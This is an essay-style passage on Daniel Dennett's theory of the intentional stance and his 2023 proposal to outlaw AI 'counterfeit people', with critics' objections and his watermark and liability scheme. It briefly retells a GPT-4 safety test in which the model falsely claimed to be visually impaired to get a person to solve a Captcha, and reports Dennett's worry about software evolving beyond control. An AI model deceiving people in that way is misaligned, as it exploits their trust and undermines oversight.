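# Daniel Dennett's warnings about counterfeit people and his theory of the intentional stance

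## Background: what the intentional stance is and why chatbots raise a problem for it

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who studied at Harvard and Oxford and taught at Tufts University from 1971. By the time of his Tanner Lectures, *The Moral First Aid Manual* (1986), he had written books on the mind, including *Content and Consciousness* (1969) and *Brainstorms* (1978), and one on free will, *Elbow Room* (1984).

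Dennett's best-known idea is the intentional stance: predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it ought to believe, want and do. He used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can usefully and reliably predict this way. He took the word "intentional" from the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. It refers to the way mental states are about things, as a belief that there is milk in the fridge is about the milk, and does not mean "on purpose". In 2023 Dennett published an essay calling for a legal ban on "counterfeit people", his name for AI products that pass as real human beings in digital settings. Whether that demand is consistent with his theory depends on exactly what the theory claims, and Dennett's claims for it grew between 1971 and 1991.

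### One chess move, predicted three ways

Dennett's usual example was a chess-playing computer. Suppose you are playing against one, have left a knight where the computer can capture it, and want to predict whether it will take the knight.

You could take the physical stance, which means establishing the chess computer's exact physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the effects of your typed move through the circuits to its reply. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, granted that this would work in principle but thought it hopeless in practice. The physical stance is mostly useful when something has broken. For example, the rules of chess won't help you predict that the computer will fail to reply because there is flood water in it.

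From the design stance, you predict what a computer will do by assuming that each part works as designed and following the program's instructions yourself, ignoring what the machine is made of. The prediction holds as long as nothing breaks. People use the same stance when they set an alarm clock and expect it to ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Dennett thought that by 1971 this method already no longer worked for chess computers, because the best programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict this way.

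The remaining strategy is the intentional stance, in which you assume that the machine is good at what it is for and ask what a good move would be. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of a chess computer that will not take a knight because it knows that doing so would open a line of play that leads to losing a rook, which it does not want. You can predict this without a circuit diagram or program listing if you can see the board and know that the machine plays to win.

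Dennett set out the procedure in a fixed order. You first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. You then work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. A chess computer ought to have beliefs about the position of the pieces, the rules, and the consequences of each available capture. Next, you use the same considerations to work out what desires it ought to have, which for the computer are to reach checkmate and to keep its rook along the way. Finally, you work out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predict that it will do that. The 1971 paper put this as a question: what is the most rational thing for the computer to do, given goals *x, y, z*, constraints *a, b, c*, and information (some of it perhaps false) *p, q, r*? That information can include facts about you, so if the computer has data on your weakness for exchanging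 knights and bishops, a good prediction has to allow for that.

The intentional stance has working rules for attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to a thing. By default, you assume it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may believe a false piece of news because he correctly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever and meant no deceit. For people, the default desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Speech allows far more specific attributions. Dennett pointed out that nobody could credit you with wanting a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy unless you had said so. For rationality, you start by assuming the ideal, as a sensible player does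 with a new opponent, and revise downward as the evidence comes in.

Someone using the intentional stance predicts that a system will do what it ought to do, so they cannot predict that it will make a mistake. If a programmer has left in a flaw that makes a chess computer take any undefended knight, even when that is a bad move, predicting the error requires knowledge of the program. The stance also does not always identify a single move. A typical position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable. Still, narrowing the field to half a dozen from a glance at the board is a substantial help in predicting the next move.

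### What makes something a believer

In 1971, Dennett presented the intentional stance as little more than a technique for prediction. He wrote that doubts about whether the computer *really* had beliefs were misplaced, because his definition required only that ascribing beliefs to the machine help you predict it. You could call them beliefs, belief-analogues, or "Intentional whatnots", and you would predict the same move.

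Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett went further and argued that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To be a believer, on this account, is simply to be "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. The predictions must be numerous as well as reliable, so something predictable in only one respect barely counts as a believer.

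Dennett's theory is a form of interpretationism, the view that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably interpretable as having them. The opposing view treats a belief rather like a virus. It is either in you or it isn't, outside observers can only make educated guesses, and a good enough look inside would settle the matter. Dennett was wary of the interpretationist label and thought he was keeping something from both views. You can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance toward a thing, but whether the stance would work is an objective fact about that thing.

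Dennett himself raised the obvious objection that this theory would count anything as having beliefs. His example was the lectern in the hall where he was speaking. If we suppose that the lectern is rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answered that this prediction gains us nothing, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and computers, the stance gives us predictions that we often have no other practical way to get.

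That rules out the lectern, but it is a weaker reason to exclude the thermostat. We can predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. Dennett counted the thermostat as a believer, but only barely, and his reasons for that qualification contain much of his theory.

We might credit the thermostat with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, or that the boiler is on. Even this is too generous, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to a different sensor and switch. Strictly, it can believe only that some *A* is too *F* or too *G*, and only the wiring makes *A* the room. But we could give the device an eye to pick out shivering occupants, an ear to hear their complaints, and enough geography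 to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if told it is in Winnipeg in December. We could also let it choose the fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without changing its inner organisation, and leaves fewer ways to interpret its internal states. Eventually only one interpretation is left for practical purposes, and we then say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

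A person has far more connections to the world than a thermostat does, so many that almost no other surroundings would fit us. There is also no obvious limit to the number of predictions other people can make about us from our beliefs and desires. Dennett held that there is "no magic moment" in the transition from the thermostat to a system that really represents the world around it. He saw the difference as one of degree, though a very great one.

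The theory therefore does require a believer's internal workings to be rich enough to produce all that behaviour, but it is permissive about how they produce it. The philosopher Stephen Stich illustrates this in a critique, *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (reprinted 2011), with one of Dennett's own examples. Mary is a human being. Ruth is a robot whose internal processes copy Mary's as closely as you like. Sally is a robot that gives the same outputs as Ruth for the same inputs but computes them in a quite different way. Sally's delays and slips may not match Mary's, and a psychologist would learn less from studying her. But all three behave alike at the level of ordinary action, so attributing Mary's beliefs to Sally predicts her behaviour just as well. On this theory, a machine can't be ruled out as a believer merely because it works differently from a brain.

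### Whether such beliefs are real

Stich objected that the theory makes beliefs into useful fictions. This position is called instrumentalism, the view that a theory's terms are tools for making predictions and need not stand for anything. Stich had good textual grounds, since Dennett had called himself an instrumentalist and had described beliefs as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action. In *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, Stich reports that Dennett later called the choice of term "a tactical error" and insisted that he had always been a realist of a sort. In the 1971 paper, Dennett is indifferent to what the computer really has and does not sound much like a realist. He does in the later papers, where he also gives an argument.

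Part of Dennett's argument answers a challenge from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If Martians were so good at physics that they could predict everything we do particle by particle, they would not need the intentional stance. We might then be believers only from the point of view of creatures too limited to do the physics. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a regularity in the world. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But they miss the regularity if they don't see that indefinitely many other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

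Dennett then imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She is pleased that the caller is coming home within the hour, hears that the boss is coming to dinner, and asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will pull up within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating each time the car will brake and turn along the route, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to him.

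Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, put this on a more general footing. Critics had pressed him to say either that beliefs are real, and so should be particular bits of the brain, or that they do not exist. He declined the choice and asked what makes any pattern real. He printed six frames of dots, all from a single program that wrote ten dots, then ten blanks, and so on, with varying amounts of random noise. When the noise is light, you can describe a frame by giving the rule and then the exceptions, which is much shorter than listing every dot. When the noise is heavy enough, no shorter description is available and there is no pattern left to find. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, summarises the idea as grounding patterns in the compressibility of data, which does not depend on anyone's taste.

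Dennett's other illustration was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. People who watch it start to see shapes, such as the "gliders" that travel diagonally across the grid. Predicting what will happen by tracking gliders is far quicker than computing every cell, but somewhat riskier, because stray cells can destroy a glider. The gliders are there even though no single cell is one, and Dennett thought that beliefs are there in people's behaviour in much the same way. A "real pattern" in this sense is a regularity that is there to be found and supports prediction, whether or not any single inner part corresponds to it.

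He also compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Taking a chair apart won't reveal its centre of gravity, but it would be odd to call it made up. Abstract objects are easy to invent, and Dennett invented a useless one to show this: his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. It has the same metaphysical standing as a centre of gravity, but people don't need it to predict or explain anything, whereas they do need centres of gravity and beliefs.

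This answers the charge that beliefs are a mere convenience, but it will not satisfy all self-described realists. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) identifies the remaining conflict as one with "strong realism", the view that beliefs are internal states that cause actions. It argues that there is not enough reason to accept strong realism or to think that everyday psychology depends on it. Dennett had left room for such inner states. In 1981 he thought it likely that some version of the "language of thought" hypothesis, on which the brain stores something like sentences, would prove correct. But he kept that hypothesis separate from the pattern in behaviour, which he regarded as already established. He also accepted that the pattern has gaps, so that when someone deceives himself or seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs he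 has.

### From intentional systems to persons

In 1971 Dennett recommended the idea of an intentional system partly because it leaves aside what a thing is made of, whether it is conscious and whether it has any moral standing. He observed that it is much easier to decide whether a machine can be an intentional system than whether it can be conscious or morally responsible. In the same passage he wrote that whatever else a person might be, "he is an Intentional system", so whatever is true of intentional systems as such is true of persons. But what is true of persons need not be true of every intentional system, because some intentional systems are not persons. The chess computer is one example, and a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, and goes for the cheese, is another.

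In *Mechanism and Responsibility*, Dennett (1973) argued that deciding to predict a thing by its reasons is separate from deciding to take a moral stance toward it, and so to view it as a person. His larger aim was to show that a mechanical explanation of what someone did need not cancel the person's responsibility for it. Donald MacKay and Peter Strawson had described the difference between dealing with someone as a person and handling him as a mechanism, but Dennett thought that both had failed to separate the two decisions. The first decision has no moral side. A hunter may stalk a tiger by asking what he would do in the tiger's place, and then shoot it without contradicting himself. Dennett wrote that you commit no monstrosity if you take apart the computer you play chess with, "or even the robot with whom one has long conversations". Once you have begun to treat a thing as rational,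 taking a moral stance toward it "might often turn out to be psychologically irresistible", he wrote, "but it is logically distinct".

He called this further attitude the personal stance, which means treating something as a person who can be held to account. It presupposes the intentional stance, since a thing can be held to account only if it has reasons, and it adds moral commitment. Dennett was more guarded than later summaries suggest. He wrote that the personal stance "seems to cursory views at least" to be moral commitment added to the intentional stance, which leaves open that a closer look would find something more.

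Dennett described the decision to take the personal stance as just a choice, relative to one's ends and desires and "not provably right or wrong". He said the same of the intentional stance, but that stance can be checked by whether its predictions come true. The weak point is that the 1973 essay offers no comparable check for the personal stance. It argues that logic does not compel people to treat a machine as a person, even if they find it irresistible, but it does not show that they are mistaken if they do. In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) Dennett began to limit this choice. He considered the idea that treating something as a person is partly what makes it one, alongside the requirement that the thing be able to reciprocate. Moral responsibility also requires higher-order attitudes, meaning beliefs or desires about beliefs or desires, and in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* he found little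 sign of these in the chess computer Deep Blue.

When Dennett separated the two stances in 1973, he was still declining to say whether a computer really had beliefs, so he could easily deny that the conversing robot had any claim on us. After 1981, a robot that people could predict richly and reliably from its reasons would count as a true believer, and denying it any claim on us would depend much more on the separation between the stances.

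Suppose people can reliably predict what a chatbot will write, across a wide variety of cases, by asking what it ought to believe and want. By the standard of *True Believers*, the chatbot is a believer, and no missing inner fact could show that its beliefs are fake. Yet in 2023 Dennett wanted the law to treat such a chatbot as a counterfeit if it passed for a human being. The two positions are consistent only if the counterfeit lies entirely in the claim to be a person.

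## The 2023 proposal to outlaw counterfeit people

Dennett argued for the ban in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), which The Atlantic published on 16 May. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, recalls in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* (2026) that Dennett sent him the manuscript the night before Marcus testified in the US Senate.

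The philosopher Eric Schliesser, a former student of Dennett's who had commented on a draft of the essay, called it alarmist in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023) and remarked that alarmism was not Dennett's usual manner. Dennett accepted the word that October, saying "I'm an alarmist" in Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023). He added that he would be grateful to anyone who could show him he was wrong.

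### The argument of the essay

Dennett began by discussing counterfeit money. Societies have treated counterfeiting as a very serious crime for as long as they have had money, and have often punished it with death, because it undermines the trust on which they depend. AI now allows anybody to make counterfeit people who can pass for real in many digital environments. Dennett called these "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", because they threaten human freedom as well as economies. His argument depends largely on the fact that anybody can make them. Swindlers have always pretended to be people they were not, but until recently each deception needed a person to do the talking.

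Dennett thought that counterfeit people can fool us because we naturally treat anything that seems to talk sensibly with us as a person. In the passage that Schliesser took as his starting point, Dennett called this adopting the intentional stance and said it was "almost impossible to resist, even for experts".

That sentence merges the intentional stance with the personal stance, which Dennett had kept apart in 1973. The 2023 argument requires only his earlier concession that people may find the step from one to the other irresistible. Schliesser read him this way, but added that people have historically often treated animals, and other people, as mere instruments, so the tendency to see persons everywhere can't be very strong in general. The claim has to be about products that companies design to trigger it. Decades earlier, Dennett had noticed a reaction that such designs could exploit,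 when visitors to the laboratory robot Cog responded to its crude moving eyes as if someone were looking at them.

Dennett argued that counterfeit people will do enormous damage to trust even if people learn reliable ways to expose them. He gave an example shortly before his death, in a Zoom conversation published as *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (The Spectator, 2024), when he pointed out that the interviewer might be talking to a fake Dennett. The interviewer was talking to the real one, but once convincing fakes are common, people have to doubt genuine callers too.

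Dennett then moved from trust to democracy, which he wrote depends on the informed consent of the governed. He warned that powerful people, companies and governments would use counterfeit people to control our attention and play on our fears. The counterfeits would talk us into policies and convictions that leave us open to further manipulation, or we would stop paying attention and become passive. John Danaher, a philosopher who writes on law and technology, considers this the key paragraph of the essay and discusses it in *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

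A counterfeit person can talk people into a policy only if they trust it too much, but counterfeits also do harm by making people trust each other too little. Both harms could occur in one society, and even to one person at different times. Public warnings alone could not solve Dennett's problem, because making people more suspicious would reduce the manipulation but worsen the mistrust.

Dennett's last argument was that people could lose control of these systems altogether. Unlike nuclear bombs, he wrote, "these weapons can reproduce", and evolution is not restricted to living things. Expanding on this to Tufts Now, he argued that software evolves because it copies itself with high fidelity and changes very fast, and anything with both properties evolves. He also cited Darwin's observation that to domesticate a species you must control its reproduction. Rats, bedbugs and pigeons are "synanthropic",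 which means that they have evolved to live alongside people although nobody controls their breeding. Feral pigs descend from animals whose breeding people once controlled. Dennett said that "feral synanthropic software" had already arrived.

I don't think he established this.

For software to evolve in Darwin's sense, it must be copied with variation, and some variants must leave more copies than others. Companies will presumably meet the last condition by keeping the versions that hold people's attention best. But the companies would then be breeding the software, which makes it more like livestock than like rats. Dennett mentioned recent experiments on software that other software can replicate, but did not describe them. He also retold a press story about a safety test of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-4 claimed to be visually impaired to persuade a person to solve a Captcha,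 the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The story is a good example of a machine passing as a person, but not of software reproducing.

### What the law would forbid and who would pay

Dennett wanted to outlaw both creating counterfeit people and "passing along" those made by others. He modelled this on the law against forged money, which bans spending fake notes as well as printing them. He took the aim of his proposed law from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In an essay for The Economist, which Bownds (2023) excerpted, Harari had proposed that the first regulation of AI should require it to disclose that it is AI. Harari thought democracy would be over if people could not tell whether they were talking to a human.

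Dennett proposed enforcing disclosure with a watermark modelled on the EURion Constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes that many photocopiers detect and will not copy. According to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he believed that computer scientists could put similar, almost indelible patterns into the output of AI systems. The makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software to detect the pattern and interrupt the fake message with a warning. He admitted that the banknote system was not foolproof, but thought it so costly to beat that almost nobody, governments included, would think it worthwhile.

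The penalties fall on several groups:

- Anyone who disables a watermark, or passes along technology from which someone has removed it, would face "horrific penalties".
- AI companies would be liable for any misuse of their products, and of the products of their products. The second part follows from Dennett's belief that these systems can evolve.
- Liability would be strict, so a court would not need proof of negligence or bad intent.
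- Executives would risk spending the rest of their lives in prison. Dennett opposed the death penalty, so this was the most severe punishment he could propose.

Strict liability is the least radical item here. As Schliesser noted, it is already common in product liability law around the world.

The comparison with banknotes is imperfect because the EURion pattern that stops a copier is on genuine notes, whereas Dennett's watermark would be on the fakes. Unlike a central bank marking its own notes, a swindler has every reason to leave the mark off. The scheme therefore works only if the developer builds in the watermark before the swindler gets hold of the system, which helps to explain why Dennett put so much of the liability on developers. It would not stop a developer beyond the reach of the law from leaving the watermark out. Defeating the watermark might well be too expensive for most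 governments, but a government could avoid it by training its own model without one.

### The milder proposals of 2019

Dennett had argued much of this four years earlier in "What Can We Do?", a chapter in the collection *Possible Minds*. WIRED printed an adaptation as *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019). He started from a remark by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1950 that thinking machines were helpless by themselves but that some people might use them to control the rest. Dennett wrote that "we're making tools, not colleagues". He thought the great danger was failing to appreciate the difference, and he wanted political and legal innovations to mark it.

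Dennett already expected AI to produce almost undetectable forgeries of recordings, and wondered whether photographs would soon stop counting as evidence. He also said that destroying a reputation for credibility is much easier than protecting one. But he did not foresee large language models, the networks trained to continue text that underlie today's chatbots, and told Tufts Now that they had been largely unanticipated, "certainly by me". In 2019 he worried that people would mistake fairly limited systems for general intelligence, and he blamed the designers for encouraging this.

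Dennett's example was Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show Jeopardy!. IBM's advertisements suggested that Watson could hold a general conversation, which it could not. Dennett traced the habit of making machines seem human to Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by whether they could fool a judge, and to the early chatbot ELIZA. Its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, was dismayed at how easily such a shallow program drew people into heart-to-heart conversations. Dennett wanted people in AI to admit that humanoid embellishments are false advertising and to condemn them. He thought anyone who encouraged people to trust a system more than it deserved should be morally and legally accountable.

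Dennett also proposed licensing and bonding the operators of powerful AI systems, as societies license pharmacists and crane operators. A bonded operator has a financial guarantee to cover any damage. He expected insurers to push makers to look for weaknesses in their products and train operators to watch for them. Makers would have to publish the kinds of question that a system cannot responsibly answer, in lists far longer than those of side effects in drug advertisements, and would pay heavy penalties for any flaws they "overlooked".

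To get a licence, an operator would have to pass Dennett's inverted Turing test, which tests the human judge instead of the machine. The operator, acting as judge, would have to spot the gaps in the system and the places where it goes beyond its competence. Dennett thought the training would be demanding because people have such a strong urge to credit an apparently intelligent agent with human powers of thought.

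Dennett conceded that the capacity to resist treating an apparent person as a person is "an ugly talent, reeking of racism or ...". He expected that many people would find it morally repugnant to cultivate this talent, and that even the best operators would sometimes give in and befriend their tools. People have often refused to see other human beings as persons, and the inverted test would train operators in a similar refusal. Dennett accepted this drawback for a small group of professionals.

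By 2023 the people at risk included anyone with a telephone. A state can hardly license everyone who might receive a call from a stranger, as it licenses crane operators. If the whole population had to learn the ugly talent, people would also practise it on one another, because they would often be unsure which callers were real. This seems the best reason for Dennett's change of approach. The 2019 proposals relied partly on training users to resist an illusion, while the law he proposed in 2023 would stop companies and swindlers from creating it. He kept his reliance on insurers and liability, and his dislike of fake human touches.

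### What would count as a counterfeit

The philosopher Crispin Sartwell attacked the proposal on Twitter and later described the quarrel in *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* (Splice Today, 2024). He complained that Dennett never defined "counterfeit person", so nobody could tell what Dennett wanted to punish. Sartwell asked whether the term covered ChatGPT, Siri, his Roomba, his cat or video game characters. He joked that the novelist Martin Amis was relieved to have died before anyone could prosecute him for creating counterfeit persons. Dennett replied by email that Sartwell was misrepresenting his view but, by Sartwell's account, never said how.

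Dennett should have defined counterfeit people, but his remedy, a required mark saying that something is AI, implies most of a definition. The mark would be pointless if the law banned all human-like software, so the offence must be passing as a human being, not merely resembling one. Siri and characters in games or novels are therefore not counterfeits.

A harder case is someone who knows she is typing to a chatbot but comes to treat it as a friend anyway. A reader who commented on Schliesser's essay expected people to do this out of emotional need. A label or watermark would give such a user no new information, and it may not help her much if, as Dennett believed, even experts can hardly resist doing the same. His 2019 proposal to condemn the human touches themselves would apply to her chatbot. Marcus wants a stricter rule that would bar chatbots from using the first person at all. He would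 also forbid deepfakes of living people's voices and images without their express consent, with exceptions for cases such as obvious parody.

### Whether forged money did the harm that Dennett claimed

Schliesser doubts the history behind the opening comparison. He thinks counterfeit money mainly hurt the sovereign, who paid salaries and demanded taxes in the same currency. Forgery weakened this source of power. It could also cause inflation, but Schliesser thinks this was a minor problem and not why rulers made forgery a capital crime. In many periods, counterfeits helped trade when gold and silver coins were scarce. States abolished the death penalty for forgery after power began to pass from sovereigns to parliaments in the nineteenth century, and Schliesser suspects they had realised that a large, plural society could withstand a good deal of forgery.

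Tim Worstall, a reader, replied to Schliesser by distinguishing two kinds of counterfeiting. Some counterfeiters made coins out of inferior metal, which destroyed confidence in the coinage. Others used the right metal but struck the coins outside the royal mint, which deprived the king of his fee. Eighteenth-century England could hang people for either. Schliesser accepted the point. A machine that passes as human is like the coin of inferior metal, because people who accept it do not get what they think they are getting. Dennett can therefore keep the comparison if he limits it to that kind of forgery.

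If states reduced the punishment for forgery and their currencies survived, the comparison with counterfeit money does not support Dennett's proposal of life imprisonment. He would have to argue that counterfeit people are far more dangerous than counterfeit money ever was. He believed this, but he needs grounds for it other than the comparison.

### The risk of surveillance

Schliesser's larger worry is overreaction. He borrows the phrase "road to serfdom" from the economist Friedrich Hayek for cases in which decision-makers unintentionally cause a loss of freedom that a good observer could have foreseen. Dennett's essay describes one such road, on which companies pursuing profit lead people into subjection. Schliesser sees another, on which people who are afraid of deception may accept so many identity checks that they end up in a surveillance society, losing the benefits of open networks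 and some of the trust they were trying to protect.

Dennett has a reasonable reply. His watermark marks machines, so people would not have to prove they are human, as they would if everyone had to show identification before speaking online. But this advantage lasts only as long as the watermark works. If unmarked fakes become common, the obvious next step is to certify genuine people, which is the outcome Schliesser fears. Even the original scheme puts software on every phone and television to examine what arrives. Schliesser wanted governments to start taking expert testimony at once and to write laws that addressed both dangers, so he and Dennett differ mostly over how forceful the laws should be.

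They also differ over how much is at stake. Schliesser pointed out that digital environments are not the whole of civilisation, since politicians still have to vote in person and couples have to turn up to marry. A commenter added that a counterfeit person who arranges a date will not appear. Another answered that school boards had moved their meetings to Zoom during the pandemic, and that some people wanted to keep taking part online. Face-to-face life offers a refuge, but a society that had to retreat into it would already have suffered much of the loss Dennett predicted.

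Schliesser also rejects the premise that democracy depends on informed consent, which he thinks is probably an impossible ideal in a large society with a complex division of knowledge. Parties, the press, interest groups, academics and civil servants make up imperfectly for what voters don't know. That is a fair description of how democracies manage, but Dennett's worry still applies, because journalists and parties also have to decide whose testimony to believe and which letters come from actual constituents. Counterfeit people could mislead these institutions as well as the voters who rely on them.

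### Fraud without AI

Another objection is that the same harms occur without AI. Alex SL, a commenter on Schliesser's essay, argued that human fraudsters already extract money from lonely people on dating apps and some journalists already lie freely, so AI would only make fraud slightly more efficient. The commenter added that people who are already hard to fool would remain so.

A second commenter, Kevin, replied with the example of a grandmother whose grandchild is at college. A determined swindler can already research the family, call her pretending to be the grandchild and ask for $100 for textbooks. With AI, a swindler could do this to every such grandmother. Many would lose $100, and none of them would trust a phone call again. The loss of trust is what matters for Dennett's argument, and it depends on scale, because a swindler without AI can't call enough people to cause it.

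Alex SL replied that such careful targeting would be expensive in computing and design, and made more sense against a few wealthy victims. That was in June 2023, and the costs have since fallen. In 2026 Marcus wrote that anybody's appearance could now be faked for almost nothing, given enough data, and that people could have OpenClaw, an AI agent program, make phone calls posing as a human. He also passed on a friend's story of a Canadian who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to a deepfake video of Prime Minister Mark Carney. This third-hand story suggests that the price of a convincing fake no longer protects people, though it doesn't show how common such fraud is.

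Dennett would have agreed that these harms do not require machines that think as we do. A counterfeit person, like a counterfeit banknote, only has to pass for a real one. When The Spectator asked him about the prospect of conscious machines taking over the world, he answered "Yawn!" and turned to deepfakes.

### Whose interests the ban protects

Danaher drew a comparison with the history of money. He suggested that if rulers punished forgers to protect their own power, critics of counterfeit people may be protecting the position of a "cognitive elite", the people with advanced degrees who have done well out of the information economy. He included himself and his fellow academics in that group.

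Danaher's evidence came from early studies of generative AI at work. In three studies, each of a different kind of work, the less skilled workers gained most in productivity, and a couple of studies suggested that highly skilled workers hardly gained at all. If that pattern holds, AI reduces an advantage that educated people have enjoyed, which gives them a motive for fearing it that is unrelated to democracy. Danaher acknowledged that this was speculation about motives. He also warned that the pattern might not last, and that the companies that own the technology would probably gain the most.

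The objection bears only indirectly on the proposal. A worker who drafts reports with AI gets the same benefit whether or not the software carries a label, because it can help her without passing as a person. Dennett's law would barely affect that kind of levelling. Even if educated people have a selfish reason to dislike AI, the argument about trust still has to be judged on its merits, as Danaher conceded when he said that his speculation left Dennett's other fears intact.

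At the end of his post, Danaher makes a more damaging point. He doubts that AI threatens freedom mainly through its person-like properties. An algorithm that chooses what people see can control their attention without pretending to be anyone, and Dennett's watermark would not affect it. Yet control of attention is central to Dennett's paragraph on democracy. The ban would cover only cases in which people are swayed because they believe another human is talking to them. Those cases may be serious enough to justify a law, but the danger Dennett described is much broader.

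## The charge of inconsistency and Dennett's reply

In 2023 the philosopher Tim Sommers put it to Dennett that the essay on counterfeit people contradicted his own theory of mind. The charge is easiest to assess as a numbered argument:

1. Anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict from the intentional stance, over a wide range of cases, has beliefs and desires.
2. People can predict chatbots that pass as human in this way.
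3. No hidden fact separates a real mind from a perfect imitation of one.
4. So these chatbots have real minds, and the word "counterfeit" has nothing left to mean.

The first premise is the doctrine of *True Believers*. The third follows from it, because if having beliefs consists in being interpretable as having them, a perfect imitation has them too. The second is a factual claim about chatbots, which Dennett could dispute. Even if he grants all three, they imply only that chatbots have beliefs and desires, whereas he had called them counterfeit *people*. To show that he contradicts himself, a critic must also assume that anything with beliefs and desires is a person.

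Dennett denied that assumption in his answer to Sommers. LLMs, he said, "aren't persons, lacking higher order desires". A higher-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's desire not to want cigarettes. Dennett did not say that LLMs lack beliefs or ordinary desires, so his reply rejects only the inference from having a mind to being a person. A chatbot could then be a real intentional system and a counterfeit person, much as cut glass can be real glass and a counterfeit diamond.

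Dennett had distinguished intentional systems from persons long before anyone accused him of inconsistency. In *Conditions of Personhood*, he called it obvious that being an intentional system is not enough to make something a person, although every person must be one. His examples of intentional systems there include a potted ivy that "seeks" the light around a corner and a young spruce that, Maine loggers told him, "wants to spread his limbs". He preferred to count such plants as very low-grade intentional systems rather than draw a line above which beliefs and desires became real.

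Readers of Daily Nous had the same argument. One complained that Dennett, after forty years with a single criterion for intentionality, suddenly expected people to tell real intentional systems from counterfeit ones, and so owed them a new criterion. Another replied that Dennett had said nothing about counterfeit intentional systems and had never used "person" to mean "intentional system", and Dennett's texts show that this second reader is right.

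### The sentence that invites the charge

Dennett was partly to blame for the confusion, because in the 2023 essay he used "intentional stance" as the name for our inclination to treat talking machines as persons. If that description is exact, anyone who takes the intentional stance toward a chatbot is already treating it as a person. Combined with his doctrine that a thing really is a believer if the stance works on it, this lets critics easily conclude that the chatbot really is a person. Critics can find in that sentence of the essay the assumption that Dennett denied in his reply to Sommers.

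Dennett had made a similar slip in his 1976 paper, even though that is the paper that most clearly separates persons from intentional systems in general. When he discussed the idea that treating something as a person helps to make it one, he called this treatment a "personal stance". A page later, he listed being the object of "a certain stance" among the features that define all intentional systems, including ivy. Conflating the two stances did no harm in 1976, because he went on to add further conditions for being a person. The Atlantic essay had no room for those conditions, and a reader who knew only the slogan of the intentional stance would not have guessed that they existed.

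Schliesser explains why people easily confuse taking the intentional stance toward something with granting it personhood, a moral or legal status. He distinguishes the stance as a method, which cognitive scientists and economists use to analyse all kinds of agents, from its use as an everyday habit. In everyday life, we often recognise someone as a person first, and ask what they believe and want because they have that status. He gives the example of people asking what a comatose patient would wish. They ask because of who the patient is, even though the patient is doing nothing that anyone needs to predict. Because the stance and the status nearly always occur together in ordinary life, it feels natural to confer the status whenever the stance succeeds.

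But as Schliesser says, our success in treating something as an intentional system does not imply that it is a person, or even that it should be one. He thinks the tendency to treat things this way helps explain how a Google engineer convinced himself that he was talking to a sentient person, an observation he credits to Joshua Miller.

The essay doesn't need the inference, since its argument depends on what people tend to do rather than on what they are entitled to conclude. Without the inference, though, the victim's mistake has to be described differently. A woman who thinks that the voice on the telephone wants her bank details may be using the intentional stance to predict it well. She goes wrong if she feels that she owes it a polite hearing, or believes it because it has given its word.

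Someone could also accept the inference that Schliesser rejects, and treat every intentional system as a person. Schliesser suspects that some Oxford transhumanists and their allies are counting on this. He adds that modern longtermism, the movement that gives great moral weight to the far future, seems committed to moving from the intentional stance to personhood or moral worth. But no one could combine that inference with Dennett's definition of an intentional system, which is broad enough to include thermostats, because thermostats would then count as persons.

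The philosopher Tim Bayne draws a different lesson from the same passage, suggesting in *The stories of Daniel Dennett* (2024) that the Atlantic essay gives us reason to doubt the theory itself. He writes that we can hardly resist taking the intentional stance toward ChatGPT and other LLMs, but that this doesn't settle whether they have beliefs and desires. If it doesn't, having beliefs and desires must require something more than our taking the stance.

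Bayne is right that the temptation settles nothing, but Dennett never made temptation the test. His theory requires the stance to yield many correct predictions across many kinds of case. People confided in the chatbot ELIZA, but anyone who tried to predict its replies from its supposed sympathy for them would soon have failed. Conversely, someone may feel no temptation to credit a chess program with wanting to win, and predict its moves badly as a result. Dennett's phrase "almost impossible to resist" describes a human reaction and leaves open how well the stance works on a chatbot.

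### Zombies

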